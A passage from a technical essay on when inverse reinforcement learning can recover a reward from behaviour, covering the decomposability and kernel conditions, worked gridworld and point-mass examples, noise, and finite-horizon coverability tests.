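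If the demonstrator had been able to stay, its behaviour would have ruled out the altered reward. Gleave and Toyer note that a "stay" action links all the cells. In a gridworld, one cell that allows staying is enough, because its successors include cells of both colours. More generally, if the agent can reach every state and undo any move in one step, any two states an even number of steps apart are linked, because the state between two others can reach both. The condition therefore holds exactly when some route back to its starting point has an odd number of steps. Waiting for one step is such a route, as is a triangle of two straight moves and a diagonal one.

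Bumping into a wall also counts if the agent then stays where it is. Many gridworlds work this way, but in others the agent can't choose to move into a wall. Whether a maze meets the condition can therefore depend on how its code handles walls, a detail most papers are unlikely to report.

A checkerboard is the two-colour case of a periodic environment, in which the agent passes through several classes of states in a fixed order. Cao and colleagues point out that adding any number c to the rewards in one class and subtracting c/γ from those in the next doesn't affect behaviour. For example, if the state includes the day of the week, we can't infer from the agent's behaviour how much it likes Saturdays as such, because Saturday comes whatever the agent does.

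### Tasks that never go back

A starting state that the agent never revisits leaves only its own reward undetermined. In a tree-shaped task, where every choice leads to a new state, the problem affects the whole environment. Each state has only one predecessor, apart from any loop at the end, so states are linked only if they share a predecessor.

A tree with two rounds of two-way choices has seven states, and the agent stays forever in the final state it reaches. The algorithm leaves four groups: the start, the two states after the first choice, and the two pairs of final states. Four of the seven rewards are free because the agent's behaviour determines only three numbers, one for each choice.

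Text generation has this shape if the state is the text written so far and each action adds a word, since later actions can't change earlier words. If the reward of any unfinished text is raised by γ and the reward of each of its one-word continuations is lowered by 1, the changes cancel after discounting, because every longer text that begins this way passes through both. The writer's choices therefore show which continuation it prefers, but not at which word the reward arrives. All states would be directly linked if the state were only the latest word and any word could follow any other, but then the reward could depend only on that word.

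The end of a task can also make the reward ambiguous. Suppose that reaching a goal ends the task, and treat "finished" as a state that the agent never leaves. All actions at the goal lead to this state, so it is linked with no other state. Even if we know that the finished state's reward is 0, the other rewards remain ambiguous. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere produces the same behaviour as a reward of 0 at the goal and −0.1 for every step before it. If the agent arrives after T steps, its total is 0.9^T under the first reward and 0.9^T − 1 under the second. An observer can't tell whether the agent values the goal or merely dislikes the delay. The two rewards differ by more than a constant, because the second is lower by 1 at the goal and by 0.1 at each state before it.

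### Why the algorithm does not settle the benchmarks

The algorithm needs a complete list of possible transitions, which nobody has for most benchmarks. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL for environments whose transitions the learner can only sample by acting. Such samples can confirm the condition but not refute it. If the observed transitions already join all states into one group, the condition holds. If several groups remain, the condition may fail, or the transition that would join them may not have occurred yet.

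More data eventually resolves this problem in a finite environment where a soft-optimal agent can get from every state to every other. Cao and colleagues note that such an agent keeps trying every action in every state. In tree-shaped tasks and tasks that end, the agent can't keep returning to every state, so the observer needs many separate runs. More data doesn't help with states the demonstrator can't reach, since it never acts there.

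The rules of Atari games are known exactly, because the benchmark runs the original programs, but the games may have too many states to check. The console had 128 bytes of working memory, which allows up to 2^1024 states, so an algorithm that takes time in proportion to the number of transitions is useless. It may be easier to find a feature that the agent can't control. For instance, if a game's memory contains a counter that advances with every frame, states with different counts are never linked and the condition fails. This applies only if the state includes the counter, so the answer may be different if the researcher defines the state as the last few screen images.

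An environment can meet the condition and still yield a poor reward estimate if meeting it depends on rare transitions. For example, a checkerboard gridworld where the agent can stay put only by bumping into one particular wall meets the condition, but the probability of bumping is the only evidence on how the white cells compare with the black ones. If the demonstrations contain four bumps, the estimated log probability has a standard error of about 0.5. Dividing by γ = 0.9 gives an error of about 0.56 in the difference in value between the colours. The estimated reward could then easily be 0.56 too low on every white cell and 0.5 too high on every black one, which is a large error if the reward at the goal is 1.

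The condition either holds or fails, so it can't show how sensitive the recovered reward is to errors in the estimated policy. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how well conditioned the underlying linear equations are, using the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because a constant u solves the equations.) When this ratio is large, small errors in the policy can cause large errors in the reward.

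The definition has also caused confusion because Fu and colleagues don't say what role actions play in a link. Averaging the probability of reaching a state over the agent's actions would work for a finite set of actions but not for a continuous one, where the chance of landing on any exact state is usually zero. Gleave and Toyer's version avoids this problem by specifying an action for each of the two states. The two actions can be the same, so chance alone can link two states in a noisy environment.

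When states are continuous, the expert normally visits any single point with probability zero, and the result in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does not determine the reward on events with probability zero. But the decomposability condition concerns links between single points, so a chain of links can formally exist and still give no information about the reward.

### A mass on a line

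For some continuous environments we can answer the question by hand. The following derivation uses only the definition of linked states. Suppose that the next state is

s' = As + Ba,

where the state s is a list of n numbers, the action a is a list of m numbers of any size, and A and B are fixed matrices, with A invertible. From s the agent can reach As plus anything in the range of B, meaning every vector that B can produce from some action. The successor sets of different states are therefore shifted copies of one another, like parallel lines or planes.

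Two states x and y are 1-step linked exactly when x − y lies in the range of B, because A is invertible and so some state can then reach both in one step. Chaining links connects no additional states, since the sum of two vectors in the range is also in the range. All states are therefore linked only if the range is the whole space, so B must have full row rank, n. The agent then needs at least as many independent controls as the state has dimensions. This is much stricter than controllability, which lets the agent take several steps to reach a given state.

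A mass on a frictionless line fails this test. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity v, but the agent controls only the acceleration a. In each time step of length dt,

v' = v + a·dt

x' = x + v'·dt.

The second line can be rearranged to x' − v'·dt = x. So the quantity "position minus velocity times dt" is a feature of the next state that the agent can't influence, since it always equals the current position. Any function w of this quantity can serve as u. Then u(s) = w(x − v·dt) and u(s') = w(x), and the invariance equation becomes

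r'(s) − r(s) = γw(x) − w(x − v·dt).

Choose w(z) = z, dt = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The right-hand side is 0.9x − x + 0.1v, so adding

−0.1x + 0.1v

to the reward changes no behaviour.

The extra term rewards the agent when the mass starts moving to the right, but later penalties cancel that reward. Suppose the mass starts at rest at x = 0, and the agent pushes it once to a velocity of 1 and lets it coast. The extra reward is 0 at the start, then 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and so on, falling as the distance grows. It reaches zero at the tenth step and is negative from then on. Its discounted sum is exactly zero, the same as for a mass that never moves. Other motions from the same start also give zero, provided that the position grows slowly enough for its discounted value to go to zero.

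If the same agent is on a treadmill, where speed no longer changes position, the cancellation stops. Running at a velocity of 1 at x = 0 then earns an extra 0.1 in every step. But a transfer test that only increased the mass would not expose the error, because x' − v'·dt = x holds for any mass.

Limiting the size of the actions shortens the successor sets but doesn't help, because chains of links still connect all the states on each line and never lead from one line to another. A "stay" action would help, but physical tasks rarely have one. With no force applied, a moving mass coasts. It can't stay in the same state, because it would have to keep its velocity without changing its position.

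### Recovering the reward without the condition

Restricting the class of rewards can make up for the missing links. Suppose we know that the mass's reward depends only on its position. Then r' − r can't depend on velocity, and neither can γw(x) − w(x − v·dt). If x is fixed and v varies, the first term stays the same while x − v·dt takes every possible value, so w must be constant. The observer can therefore identify the reward up to a constant, even though the decomposability condition fails.

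Rewards that depend only on velocity work too. In that case the difference can't depend on x, and setting v = 0 turns it into −(1 − γ)w(x), so w must again be constant. The false term −0.1x + 0.1v can appear only when the reward may depend on both x and v. It is linear in the state, so requiring the reward to be linear, as Fu and colleagues did in their control tasks, would not exclude it.

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reports a test in which the learned reward closely matched the true reward, which at each position was minus the distance to a final state. This is good evidence that the method recovered the reward in that task, but weak evidence for the decomposability condition, because a reward based on position can be recoverable even when the condition fails. Recovery also requires a reward class that can represent the true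 reward. Standard running tasks, for example, reward forward speed, which a learner restricted to position could not represent.

### What the derivation leaves open

The linear result does not carry over to tasks with contacts, where a single wall can reverse it. For example, a wall at x = 0 might stop the mass and keep it on the right. If actions can be arbitrarily large, the agent can crash into the wall from every position in one step, leaving the mass at rest at x = 0. Every state can reach this one, so all states that the mass can get into are linked and the condition holds. But all the new links run through crashes, which a competent demonstrator would seldom have, so demonstrations would give as little evidence about the relative rewards as in the gridworld with four bumps.

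For a similar reason, it is unclear whether systems with nonlinear motion meet the condition. The simulated half-cheetah has six motors, but its state consists of nine positions and nine velocities, so its successor sets have at most six dimensions in an eighteen-dimensional space. If the system were linear, these sets would be parallel, chains of links could not cover the whole space, and the condition would fail. Because the half-cheetah's motion is nonlinear, the sets can curve and cross, and chains of links might cover the whole space.

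The identity x' − v'·dt = x doesn't settle whether the standard MuJoCo tasks meet the condition either. It would hold even under nonlinear forces such as gravity if the agent chose a new action at every physics step. But these tasks usually run several physics steps per action, and by the last of them the position already depends on that action. Proving that such a task fails the condition would require finding some other feature that the agent can't influence, while proving that it passes would require constructing chains of links between all its states, including those that involve falls and collisions.

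## 2021: the exact condition when transitions are random

Linked states guarantee that the reward can be recovered when each action in a state has only one possible next state, but not when transitions are random. In 2021, Cao and colleagues found the exact condition for recovery in finite environments, with or without random transitions.

### Linked states that reveal nothing

Cao and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which the agent has only one action, which can lead from any state to any other. Every pair of states shares a predecessor, so all states are linked. But with only one action, the agent behaves the same way under every reward.

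Extra actions don't help if they all have the same effect. Suppose an agent has ten buttons, and each one sends it to a state picked uniformly at random. All states are again linked. An agent with a state-only reward presses each button a tenth of the time, whatever the reward is.

Recovery can fail even when the actions do have different effects. Take three states and two buttons, with the same probabilities from every state:

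| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Button 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The agent can reach all three states from anywhere, so they are all linked directly. Now let u be the difference between the value functions of two rewards, as before. If the rewards produce the same behaviour, the expected next value of u must be the same for both buttons:

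½u(1) + ¼u(2) + ¼u(3) = ¼u(1) + ½u(2) + ¼u(3).

This gives u(1) = u(2), but u(3) cancels and can be anything. Let u be 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. Its expected next value is then 1/4 under either button, and with γ = 0.9 the invariance equation gives

r'(s) − r(s) = 0.9 × ¼ − u(s),

which is 0.225 in states 1 and 2 and −0.775 in state 3.

If the true reward is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere, the altered reward is 0.225 in every state. An agent rewarded only in state 3 therefore behaves like one rewarded equally in every state. Both press the two buttons equally often, because neither button changes the chance of reaching state 3. Their behavior would differ only if there were a third button that led straight to state 3.

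The decomposability condition depends only on which next states are possible. In this example, the agent can reach state 3 but can't change the probability of reaching it.

### The kernel condition

The exact condition comes from the same requirement, that the expected next value of u must not depend on the action. With any action a₀ as a reference, the requirement becomes

Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)] u(s') = 0 for every state s and action a,

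where the sum runs over the next states s'. Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues states that an observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only solutions. The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors that it turns into zero, hence the name "kernel condition".

One direction of the proof is already familiar: a constant u changes the reward only by a constant. For the other direction, suppose that a non-constant u solves the equations. Then γE[u(s')|s,a] − u(s) is the same for every action, so adding it to r gives another state-only reward with the same behaviour. Let M be the highest value of u and m the lowest. In a state where u equals M, the reward changes by at most γM − M = −(1 − γ)M. In a state where u equals m, it changes by at least −(1 − γ)m, which is a larger number. The two rewards therefore differ by more than a constant. (The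 corollary as printed allows γ = 0, but recovery then fails, because an agent that ignores the future doesn't care where its actions lead.)

The decomposability condition fails when the current state alone determines the next value of some non-constant feature, such as a cell's colour. The kernel condition fails even if the current state alone determines only the *expected* next value of such a feature.

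### Turning the condition into a calculation

For a finite environment with known transitions, the kernel condition is a question about the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are linearly independent:

1. Choose a reference action.
2. In each state, subtract the reference action's row of transition probabilities from the row of every other action.
3. Stack all the differences into one matrix, with |S| columns and (|A| − 1) × |S| rows.
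4. Compute the rank. An observer can recover the reward exactly when it is |S| − 1.

The rank can't be higher than |S| − 1, because each row of probabilities sums to 1, so each difference between rows sums to 0 and a constant u always solves the equations. If the rank is lower, the reward has |S| minus the rank free parameters, including the harmless constant shift.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues arrived at this rank test from a different problem, in which two experts act in the same environment but discount the future at different rates. They note that the test is equivalent to Corollary 3.

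In the three-state example, every state contributes the same row, (1/4, −1/4, 0), so the matrix has rank 1, but recovery requires rank 2. Changing one button in one state is enough to raise the rank to 2. If button 2 in state 3 led to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the row for state 3 would be (1/4, 0, −1/4), which would force u(1) = u(3).

The size of the matrix can also quickly rule out recovery. With two actions, each state contributes one row, and |S| − 1 of the rows must be independent, so at most one state can have two actions with the same effect. The corridor building fails this test because both buttons lead to the corridor from either room.

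Computing a rank takes more work than merging groups of linked states. If the matrix has few zeros and the number of actions is fixed, standard methods take about a thousand times as long when there are ten times as many states.

### Whether any state-only reward fits

The kernel condition concerns uniqueness, and it assumes that some state-only reward explains the behaviour in the first place. Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues shows how to check this assumption. With entropy weight 1, a state-only reward exists exactly when some function v of the state satisfies

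log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)] v(s')

for every state and action. The left side contains the log-odds that the observer can measure. The right side uses the same matrix of differences as the rank test. There are (|A| − 1) × |S| equations for |S| unknown values, so many policies have no solution.

In the three-state example, the right side is the same in every state because the buttons have the same effects everywhere. If an agent presses button 1 with probability 0.6 in state 1 but 0.4 in state 2, no state-only reward can explain its behaviour. The observer can therefore detect a wrong assumption about the reward even in an environment where the reward can't be recovered.

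An environment can also meet the kernel condition when the demonstrator's reward depends on its actions. The equations then have at most one solution up to a constant, and may have none. In that case, Cao and colleagues suggest taking the least-squares solution, a value function that makes the resulting reward depend on the action as little as possible, in a certain sense. The recovered function is an approximation and is not guaranteed to predict behaviour in a new environment.

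### When linked states are enough

Corollary 4 of Cao and colleagues identifies two cases in which the decomposability condition is both necessary and sufficient.

The first is deterministic transitions, which the separation lemma already covers. If two actions lead from the same state to x and y, the matrix of differences has a row with a 1 at x and a −1 at y. This row forces u(x) = u(y), which is a one-step link.

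The corollary also covers random transitions if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition rows equals the number of possible next states. For any possible next state x, some weighted combination of these rows is then 1 at x and 0 everywhere else. The weights can be negative, but they sum to 1 because each row does. If the expected next value of u is k under every action, applying the same weights to these expected values gives u(x) = k. All possible successors of a state therefore have the same value of u, as in a deterministic environment.

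A gridworld with slippery floors can satisfy this requirement. For example, each move might go in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Multiplying the row for "up" by 1.5 and subtracting one sixth of each of the other three rows gives a probability of 1.05 − 0.05 = 1 for going up and 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 for each other direction. The agent's choices are therefore as informative about u as they would be if it could move up with certainty.

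Corollary 4 doesn't apply to the three-state example, which has only two actions for three possible next states. But the corollary's requirement isn't necessary for recovery. The repaired version of the example still has only two actions per state, and it meets the kernel condition because different states provide different equations.

### No weaker condition can guarantee recovery

When transitions are random, the decomposability condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. If links divide the states into two or more groups, the current state determines the group of the next state, even when the exact state within that group is random. A function u that is constant within each group but differs between groups therefore violates the kernel condition.

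Cao and colleagues prove the same point with the kind of reward change that they used for periodic environments.

The kernel condition therefore implies the decomposability condition, but the three-state example shows that the converse is false. Recovery is impossible without the kernel condition, so any replacement condition that guarantees recovery must imply the kernel condition, and therefore decomposability too.

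A proposed condition therefore does not guarantee recovery if it holds in even one environment that is not decomposable. This applies when there is a single environment, the horizon is infinite and the reward can be any function of the state. A weaker condition is enough only if the problem changes, for example if the reward can depend only on position, as with the point mass on a line.

An ordinary optimal agent, which has no entropy bonus, leaves at least the same ambiguity as a soft-optimal one. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) considers the state-only rewards under which every action is optimal for such an agent in every state. Adding one of these to any other reward leaves the optimal actions unchanged. Any non-constant u that violates the kernel condition produces such a reward, given by u(s) − γE[u(s')|s,a]. In the three-state example, this reward is −0.225 in states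 1 and 2 and 0.775 in state 3.

### Why random environments pass

If someone draws every row of transition probabilities from a continuous distribution, two actions are enough to meet the kernel condition with probability one.

With two actions, the matrix of differences has |S| rows and |S| columns. If the matrix formed by removing its last row and last column has a nonzero determinant, the full matrix has rank |S| − 1. This determinant is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, and a polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

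One example with a non-zero determinant therefore completes the proof. Let action 1 keep the agent where it is, and let action 2 send it to the last state. In the difference matrix, the row for each state except the last has a 1 in that state's own column and a −1 in the last column. Removing the last row and column leaves the identity matrix, whose determinant is 1.

This confirms what counting equations suggested about Fu and colleagues' experiment with 16 states: almost any environment drawn in this way allows recovery.

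The result has little bearing on environments that people design. The exceptional environments have probability zero only if every transition probability can vary freely. In a maze or a physical system, most transitions are impossible and rules link the probabilities of the rest. These constraints can put the environment in the exceptional set.

### Noise that adds links but no information

Rolland and colleagues tested a noisy 10-by-10 gridworld. With probability α, the agent goes to a random neighbouring cell instead of making its chosen move. If a move would take the agent off the grid, it stays where it is. They found that the rank condition holds.

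The noise has nothing to do with this success. Let T₀ be the transitions without noise and N(s'|s) the random move that sometimes replaces them:

T(s'|s,a) = (1 − α)T₀(s'|s,a) + αN(s'|s).

The random move is the same for every action, so subtracting one action's row from another's cancels it and leaves (1 − α) times the difference for the gridworld without noise. As long as α is less than 1, the same functions u solve the equations for both gridworlds. The noiseless gridworld allows recovery because the agent can stay in place by pushing against the edge, so the noisy one does too.

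The same cancellation can make the decomposability condition misleading. Suppose that each move in the checkerboard gridworld now fails with probability 0.2, leaving the agent where it was. From a white cell the agent may end up on a black cell or a white one, so the two colours are linked and the decomposability condition holds. But every move from a white cell has the same 0.8 chance of ending on black. Let u be 1 on black cells and 0 on white ones. With γ = 0.9, this u adds 0.72 to the reward of every white cell and subtracts 0.82 from that of every black cell, without changing behaviour. Accidental staying therefore doesn't help identify the reward, whereas a "stay" action that the agent could choose would.

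Noise affects the point mass in a similar way. Without noise, it failed the decomposability condition because x' − v'·dt always equalled x. Now let random disturbances e₁ and e₂, drawn from normal distributions with mean zero, hit the velocity and the position in every step:

v' = v + a·dt + e₁

x' = x + v'·dt + e₂.

From any state, the mass can now land near any combination of position and velocity, so all states are linked. The old identity becomes x' − v'·dt = x + e₂, and the expected value of the right side is still x, whatever force the agent applies. Taking u = x − v·dt with γ = 0.9 and dt = 0.1 gives

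r'(s) − r(s) = −0.1x + 0.1v,

which is the same false term as before. The noise has linked every state without ruling out this false reward.

This u grows without limit, but the failure also occurs with a bounded one, u = sin(x − v·dt). Its expected next value is sin(x) times a fixed number that depends on the size of the noise, so it doesn't depend on the force either.

Noise can help recover the reward if the agent's actions affect it. Suppose harder pushes increase the variance of the disturbance e₂. Then the expected next value of (x − v·dt)² is x² plus that variance, which depends on the push, so the square no longer violates the kernel condition. The linear function x − v·dt still violates it, because a disturbance with mean zero doesn't change its expected next value.

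### Variables outside the agent's control

Many models include an exogenous variable, meaning one that affects the agent but that the agent can't affect, such as the weather, customer demand or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues show in Corollary 6 that a single exogenous variable is enough to prevent recovering the reward.

Suppose the weather in the two-room building is either sunny or rainy. The next day is sunny with probability 0.8 after a sunny day and 0.5 after a rainy day. Each state is a combination of a room and the weather, and the agent can reach all four combinations from any state, so all states are linked. The day of the week, by contrast, follows a fixed order and so breaks the decomposability condition.

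Let u be 1 when it is sunny and 0 when it rains. Its expected next value is 0.8 after a sunny day and 0.5 after a rainy one, whichever button the agent presses. With γ = 0.9, an observer can't detect a change that lowers the reward of every sunny state by 0.28 and raises the reward of every rainy state by 0.45. For any other pair of changes, some choice of u produces it, so an observer can't learn from the agent's behaviour how much it likes sunshine in itself.

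It does show how the agent ranks the rooms in each kind of weather. The agent knows today's weather when it chooses its next room, and today's weather makes some weather more likely tomorrow. If the weather were independent from one day to the next, the agent would have no forecast, and its choice would reveal only how much it prefers that room on average. An agent that loves room A in sunshine and hates it in rain could behave just like one that is indifferent to it in both.

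Rolland and colleagues' result is broader than this example. It applies when rewards depend on the action and when the observer sees experts in any number of environments, as long as the variable is exogenous in all of them. The change to the reward in their proof depends only on the exogenous variable, so restricting rewards to depend only on the state would not rule it out.

They also checked an investment model from corporate finance, in which a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity follows its own random process. For two versions of the model with 400 states each, the combined matrix had rank 552, but recovering the reward required a rank of 799.

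The ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't control the variable. Adding a number to the reward of every sunny day can't change the choices of an agent that can't affect the weather. But the number matters for predicting whether the agent would move to a sunnier town.

### Continuous states

Kang states the condition for state spaces that may be continuous. If, in each state, a function's expected value at the next state is the same under every action, then the function must be constant. Kang calls this a completeness condition, after the term in statistics, where a family of probability distributions is complete if only the zero function averages to zero under all of them. In a finite environment, Kang's condition is the kernel condition. A continuous environment has no finite matrix whose rank can be computed, so the condition has to be proved for each kind of environment.

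Whether the condition holds can depend on the exact form of the noise. Suppose an agent on a line chooses a step of any length from 0 to 1 metre, then undergoes a further random displacement. Without the random displacement, chains of links would connect all positions, and an observer could recover any state-only reward.

Now suppose the displacement is uniformly random between 0 and 1 metre. The function sin(2πx) repeats every metre and averages to zero over any one-metre stretch. Its expected next value is therefore 0 whatever step the agent takes, so subtracting sin(2πx) from the reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The agent may strongly prefer the first half of each metre to the second, but it can't control which half it lands in.

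If the displacement instead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the completeness condition holds for bounded functions. Ignoring differences on a set of probability zero, averaging over a normal distribution never turns a non-constant bounded function into a constant one. But the averaging shrinks sin(2πx) to about 2.7 billionths of its original size, so although the agent's behaviour depends on which half of the metre it prefers, no realistic amount of data would show this.

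### When the condition only just holds

The same problem arises in finite environments, where the rank test doesn't detect it but the singular values that Cao and colleagues recommend checking do. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. Here the matrix of differences, multiplied by γ, turns the agent's values into the log-odds of its actions. A zero singular value corresponds to a change in values that has no effect on behaviour, and a very small one to a change that has almost none. Recovering the values from behaviour requires dividing by γ times these singular values, so an error in the log-odds can grow by a factor of up to 1/(γσ), where σ is the smallest singular value apart from the zero for constant functions.

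Suppose that in the three-state example, button 2 in state 3 leads back to state 3 with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, and to state 2 with probability 0.49 instead of 0.50. The matrix then has rank 2, with non-zero singular values of about 0.61 and 0.01, and the kernel condition holds.

Let the true reward again be 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. The value of state 3 is then about 1 higher than the values of the other states. Button 2 raises the chance of staying in state 3 by 0.01, so the log-odds of pressing it are about 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009. The agent presses it about 50.2% of the time.

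If the observer sees 10,000 choices in state 3, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of 0.02. Dividing by 0.009 gives an error of about 2.2 in the value of state 3, even if the estimates for the other states are perfect. The reward in state 3 relative to the other two states is then off by the same amount, which is more than twice the difference the observer is trying to measure. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about five million choices.

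Noise that replaces the agent's moves has a milder effect of the same kind. In Rolland and colleagues' gridworld, replacing a fraction α of the moves multiplies every singular value by 1 − α. At α = 0.9, the observer would need about a hundred times as much data for the same accuracy.

The rank test becomes unreliable if the observer must also estimate the transition probabilities. Estimation errors are random, so the estimated matrix nearly always has rank |S| − 1, for much the same reason that randomly drawn environments do. Estimates from the original three-state example would almost certainly pass the test, even though the reward can't be recovered there.

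To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require a margin. Their bound is for two environments, but the same argument works for one. Let ε be an upper limit on the largest singular value of the error in each action's estimated transition matrix. If the second-smallest singular value of the estimated differences is above 2ε√(|A| − 1), the true environment meets the kernel condition. With 10,000 observed transitions for each state and button in the three-state example, ε is about 0.01, so the margin is about 0.02. The altered version has a singular value of 0.01, so these data are not enough to distinguish it from the original.

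## 2021: a weaker condition when the task ends at a known time

If a task never ends, no condition weaker than decomposability can guarantee that an observer recovers a state-only reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks that end after a known number of steps. It gives a condition for recovering the reward in these tasks that many non-decomposable environments meet.

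A deadline can let an observer distinguish rewards that otherwise produce the same behavior. In the earlier example of a task that ends at a goal, an observer could not tell an agent that gains 1 at the goal from one that loses 0.1 for every step of delay. Suppose instead that the task ends at a known time, and the agent is next to the goal with one move left. Reaching the goal gains the first agent 1, but the second only avoids a loss of 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and one alternative move, the first agent goes to the goal 71% of the time and the second 52%.

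### A clock and a constant reward

Kim and colleagues assume deterministic transitions and a soft-optimal agent. The agent and the observer both know the horizon T (written without brackets, unlike the transition probabilities), and the agent receives no reward after that. The reward function may depend on the action as well as the state, but it does not change during the task.

The policy changes over time because the agent acts differently when little time is left. The observer therefore sees a separate policy π_t(a|s) for each time t. With T decisions, the observer has up to T × |S| × (|A| − 1) numbers from which to recover a reward table with |S| × |A| entries.

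Over an infinite horizon, behaviour in one environment never determines an action-dependent reward. It can do so when the task ends at a known time, because the last decision has no future consequences. At that decision, the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their immediate rewards. If the observer has seen the last decision in every state, the only unknown left in each state is a constant added to the reward of every action.

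A known end time would not help if the reward could also change at every step. The shaping result in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers this case, and it leaves a free potential for every state at every time. Each extra step adds new observations, but it also adds a new reward table that must be inferred from them.

### From whole paths to single steps

Kim and colleagues define two levels of recovery. A problem is weakly identifiable if two rewards produce the same behaviour only when their discounted totals differ by the same amount on every path from a given starting state. It is strongly identifiable if two rewards produce the same behaviour only when they differ by a single constant across all states and actions.

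Deterministic environments with one starting state are always weakly identifiable. Taking logs of the soft-optimal policy and adding them up along a path makes the value functions cancel in pairs, which leaves

Σ γ^t log π_t(a_t|s_t) = Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t) − V_0(s_0).

The observer can measure the left side, and V_0(s_0) is the same for every path, so the observer knows each path's total reward up to a constant. Strong identifiability then depends on whether the paths vary enough to determine the reward of each step.

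### Coverable and aperiodic graphs

Kim and colleagues describe this variety with a domain graph, which has a vertex for each state-action pair and an edge from (s,a) to (s',a') if action a can lead from s to s'. The graph is strongly connected if the agent can get from any vertex to any other. It is T₀-coverable if, from some starting vertex, the agent can reach every vertex in exactly T₀ steps. It is aperiodic if no integer greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle.

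Their Theorem 2 states that a weakly identifiable problem is strongly identifiable if its graph is T₀-coverable and the horizon is at least 2T₀. If the graph is strongly connected, coverability is also necessary. Corollary 2 replaces coverability with aperiodicity, because the two are equivalent in a strongly connected graph.

To see why the horizon is 2T₀, let Δ be the difference between two rewards with the same behaviour, so that Δ has the same discounted total on every path from the start. At any time from step T₀ onwards, the agent could be at any vertex. In particular, it could be back at the starting vertex v with m steps left, for any m up to T₀.

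From there, every continuation must give the same total of Δ, which we can call S(m). Otherwise two full paths with the same beginning would have different totals. The same holds with m − 1 steps left. A continuation of m steps is a continuation of m − 1 steps followed by one last vertex w, so

γ^m Δ(w) = S(m) − S(m − 1).

The right side does not depend on w, so Δ is the same at every vertex that the agent can reach from v in exactly m steps. When m = T₀, the agent can reach every vertex, so Δ is constant.

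For m = 1, the same argument applied to other vertices compares states that share a predecessor, as the decomposability condition does. The deadline also allows comparisons between states that share an ancestor two or more steps back, because the observer sees the agent in the same state with different amounts of time left.

Aperiodicity provides these common ancestors. If an agent can return to its starting point in 2 steps or in 3, it can combine the two cycles to return in any number of steps from 2 upwards. Kim and colleagues use the general fact that cycle lengths with no common divisor greater than 1 can be combined to give every sufficiently large number. The agent can then repeat cycles for as many steps as it needs before heading for any chosen vertex, and arrive at exactly the required time.

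In a periodic graph, the starting vertex and the time elapsed determine which class of vertices the agent is in. Adding a constant to the reward of every vertex in one class therefore changes the total reward of all paths from the same start by the same amount, so the change can't be detected however long the horizon is. The checkerboard gridworld without a "stay" action and the corridor building therefore still fail the weaker condition.

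A strongly connected environment that meets the decomposability condition is aperiodic, since otherwise the class of the next state would be a feature that the agent can't control. The converse is false, because the earlier ring of three states, where the agent can stay only in A, is aperiodic but not decomposable. A mass on a frictionless line also has a self-transition, because a mass at rest stays at rest if the agent applies no force. The theorem covers only finitely many states, but the false reward found earlier for the mass would affect the agent's behavior here too, since it makes the agent care where the mass is at the end.

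Kim and colleagues list MuJoCo tasks and mazes among the environments with strongly connected graphs, and think it reasonable to expect a physics environment to have a static state. They do not prove either property for a particular benchmark, but this requirement is still much easier to meet than linking every state with every other.

Knowing when the task ends helps little in tree-shaped tasks. In text generation, for example, the state is all the text so far, so each state occurs with only one amount of time left, and the observer can never compare the same state at two distances from the end.

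### Two tests

For strongly connected graphs, Kim and colleagues test aperiodicity with an algorithm that Denardo published in 1977. One way to compute the period is as follows:

1. Starting from any vertex, find the smallest number of steps d(v) to each vertex v.
2. For each edge from v to w, compute d(v) + 1 − d(w).
3. Take the greatest common divisor of these numbers. The graph is aperiodic if it is 1.

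The time and memory needed are proportional to the number of edges. A deterministic gridworld with a million cells and four actions has 4 million vertices and 16 million edges, which a computer can process easily. A graph of states alone has cycles of the same lengths but only 4 million edges, so it gives the same answer with less work.

If the graph is not strongly connected, aperiodicity is not enough, so Kim and colleagues test coverability directly. They build a matrix M of transition probabilities between the |V| vertices, with actions chosen at random, and compute M^(|V|²). They prove that this power is high enough to detect any coverable graph. The graph passes if the row of M^(|V|²) for a starting vertex has no zeros, meaning the agent can reach every vertex from there in exactly |V|² steps.

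Repeated squaring takes time on the order of |V|³ log |V|, but the matrix has |V|² entries, or 16 trillion for the gridworld above.

Passing this test guarantees that the reward is recoverable for a long enough horizon, but the reward can also be recoverable when the test fails. Suppose runs can start in either of two rooms, and from each room the agent can stay or move to a shared hall, which it never leaves. The agent can't reach either room from the other, so the test fails. But runs from each room determine the difference between that room's reward and the hall's, and the two differences together determine the whole reward up to a constant.

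### Three states and seven decisions

Cao and colleagues illustrate the effect of a deadline with a three-state environment. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B. The cycle A→B→A has length 2 and the cycle A→C→B→A has length 3, so the environment is aperiodic. B and C share the predecessor A, but A shares no predecessor with either of them, so the environment is not decomposable.

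Over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.9, take u(A) = 1 and u(B) = u(C) = 0. The invariance equation gives

r'(A) − r(A) = 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1

r'(B) − r(B) = 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

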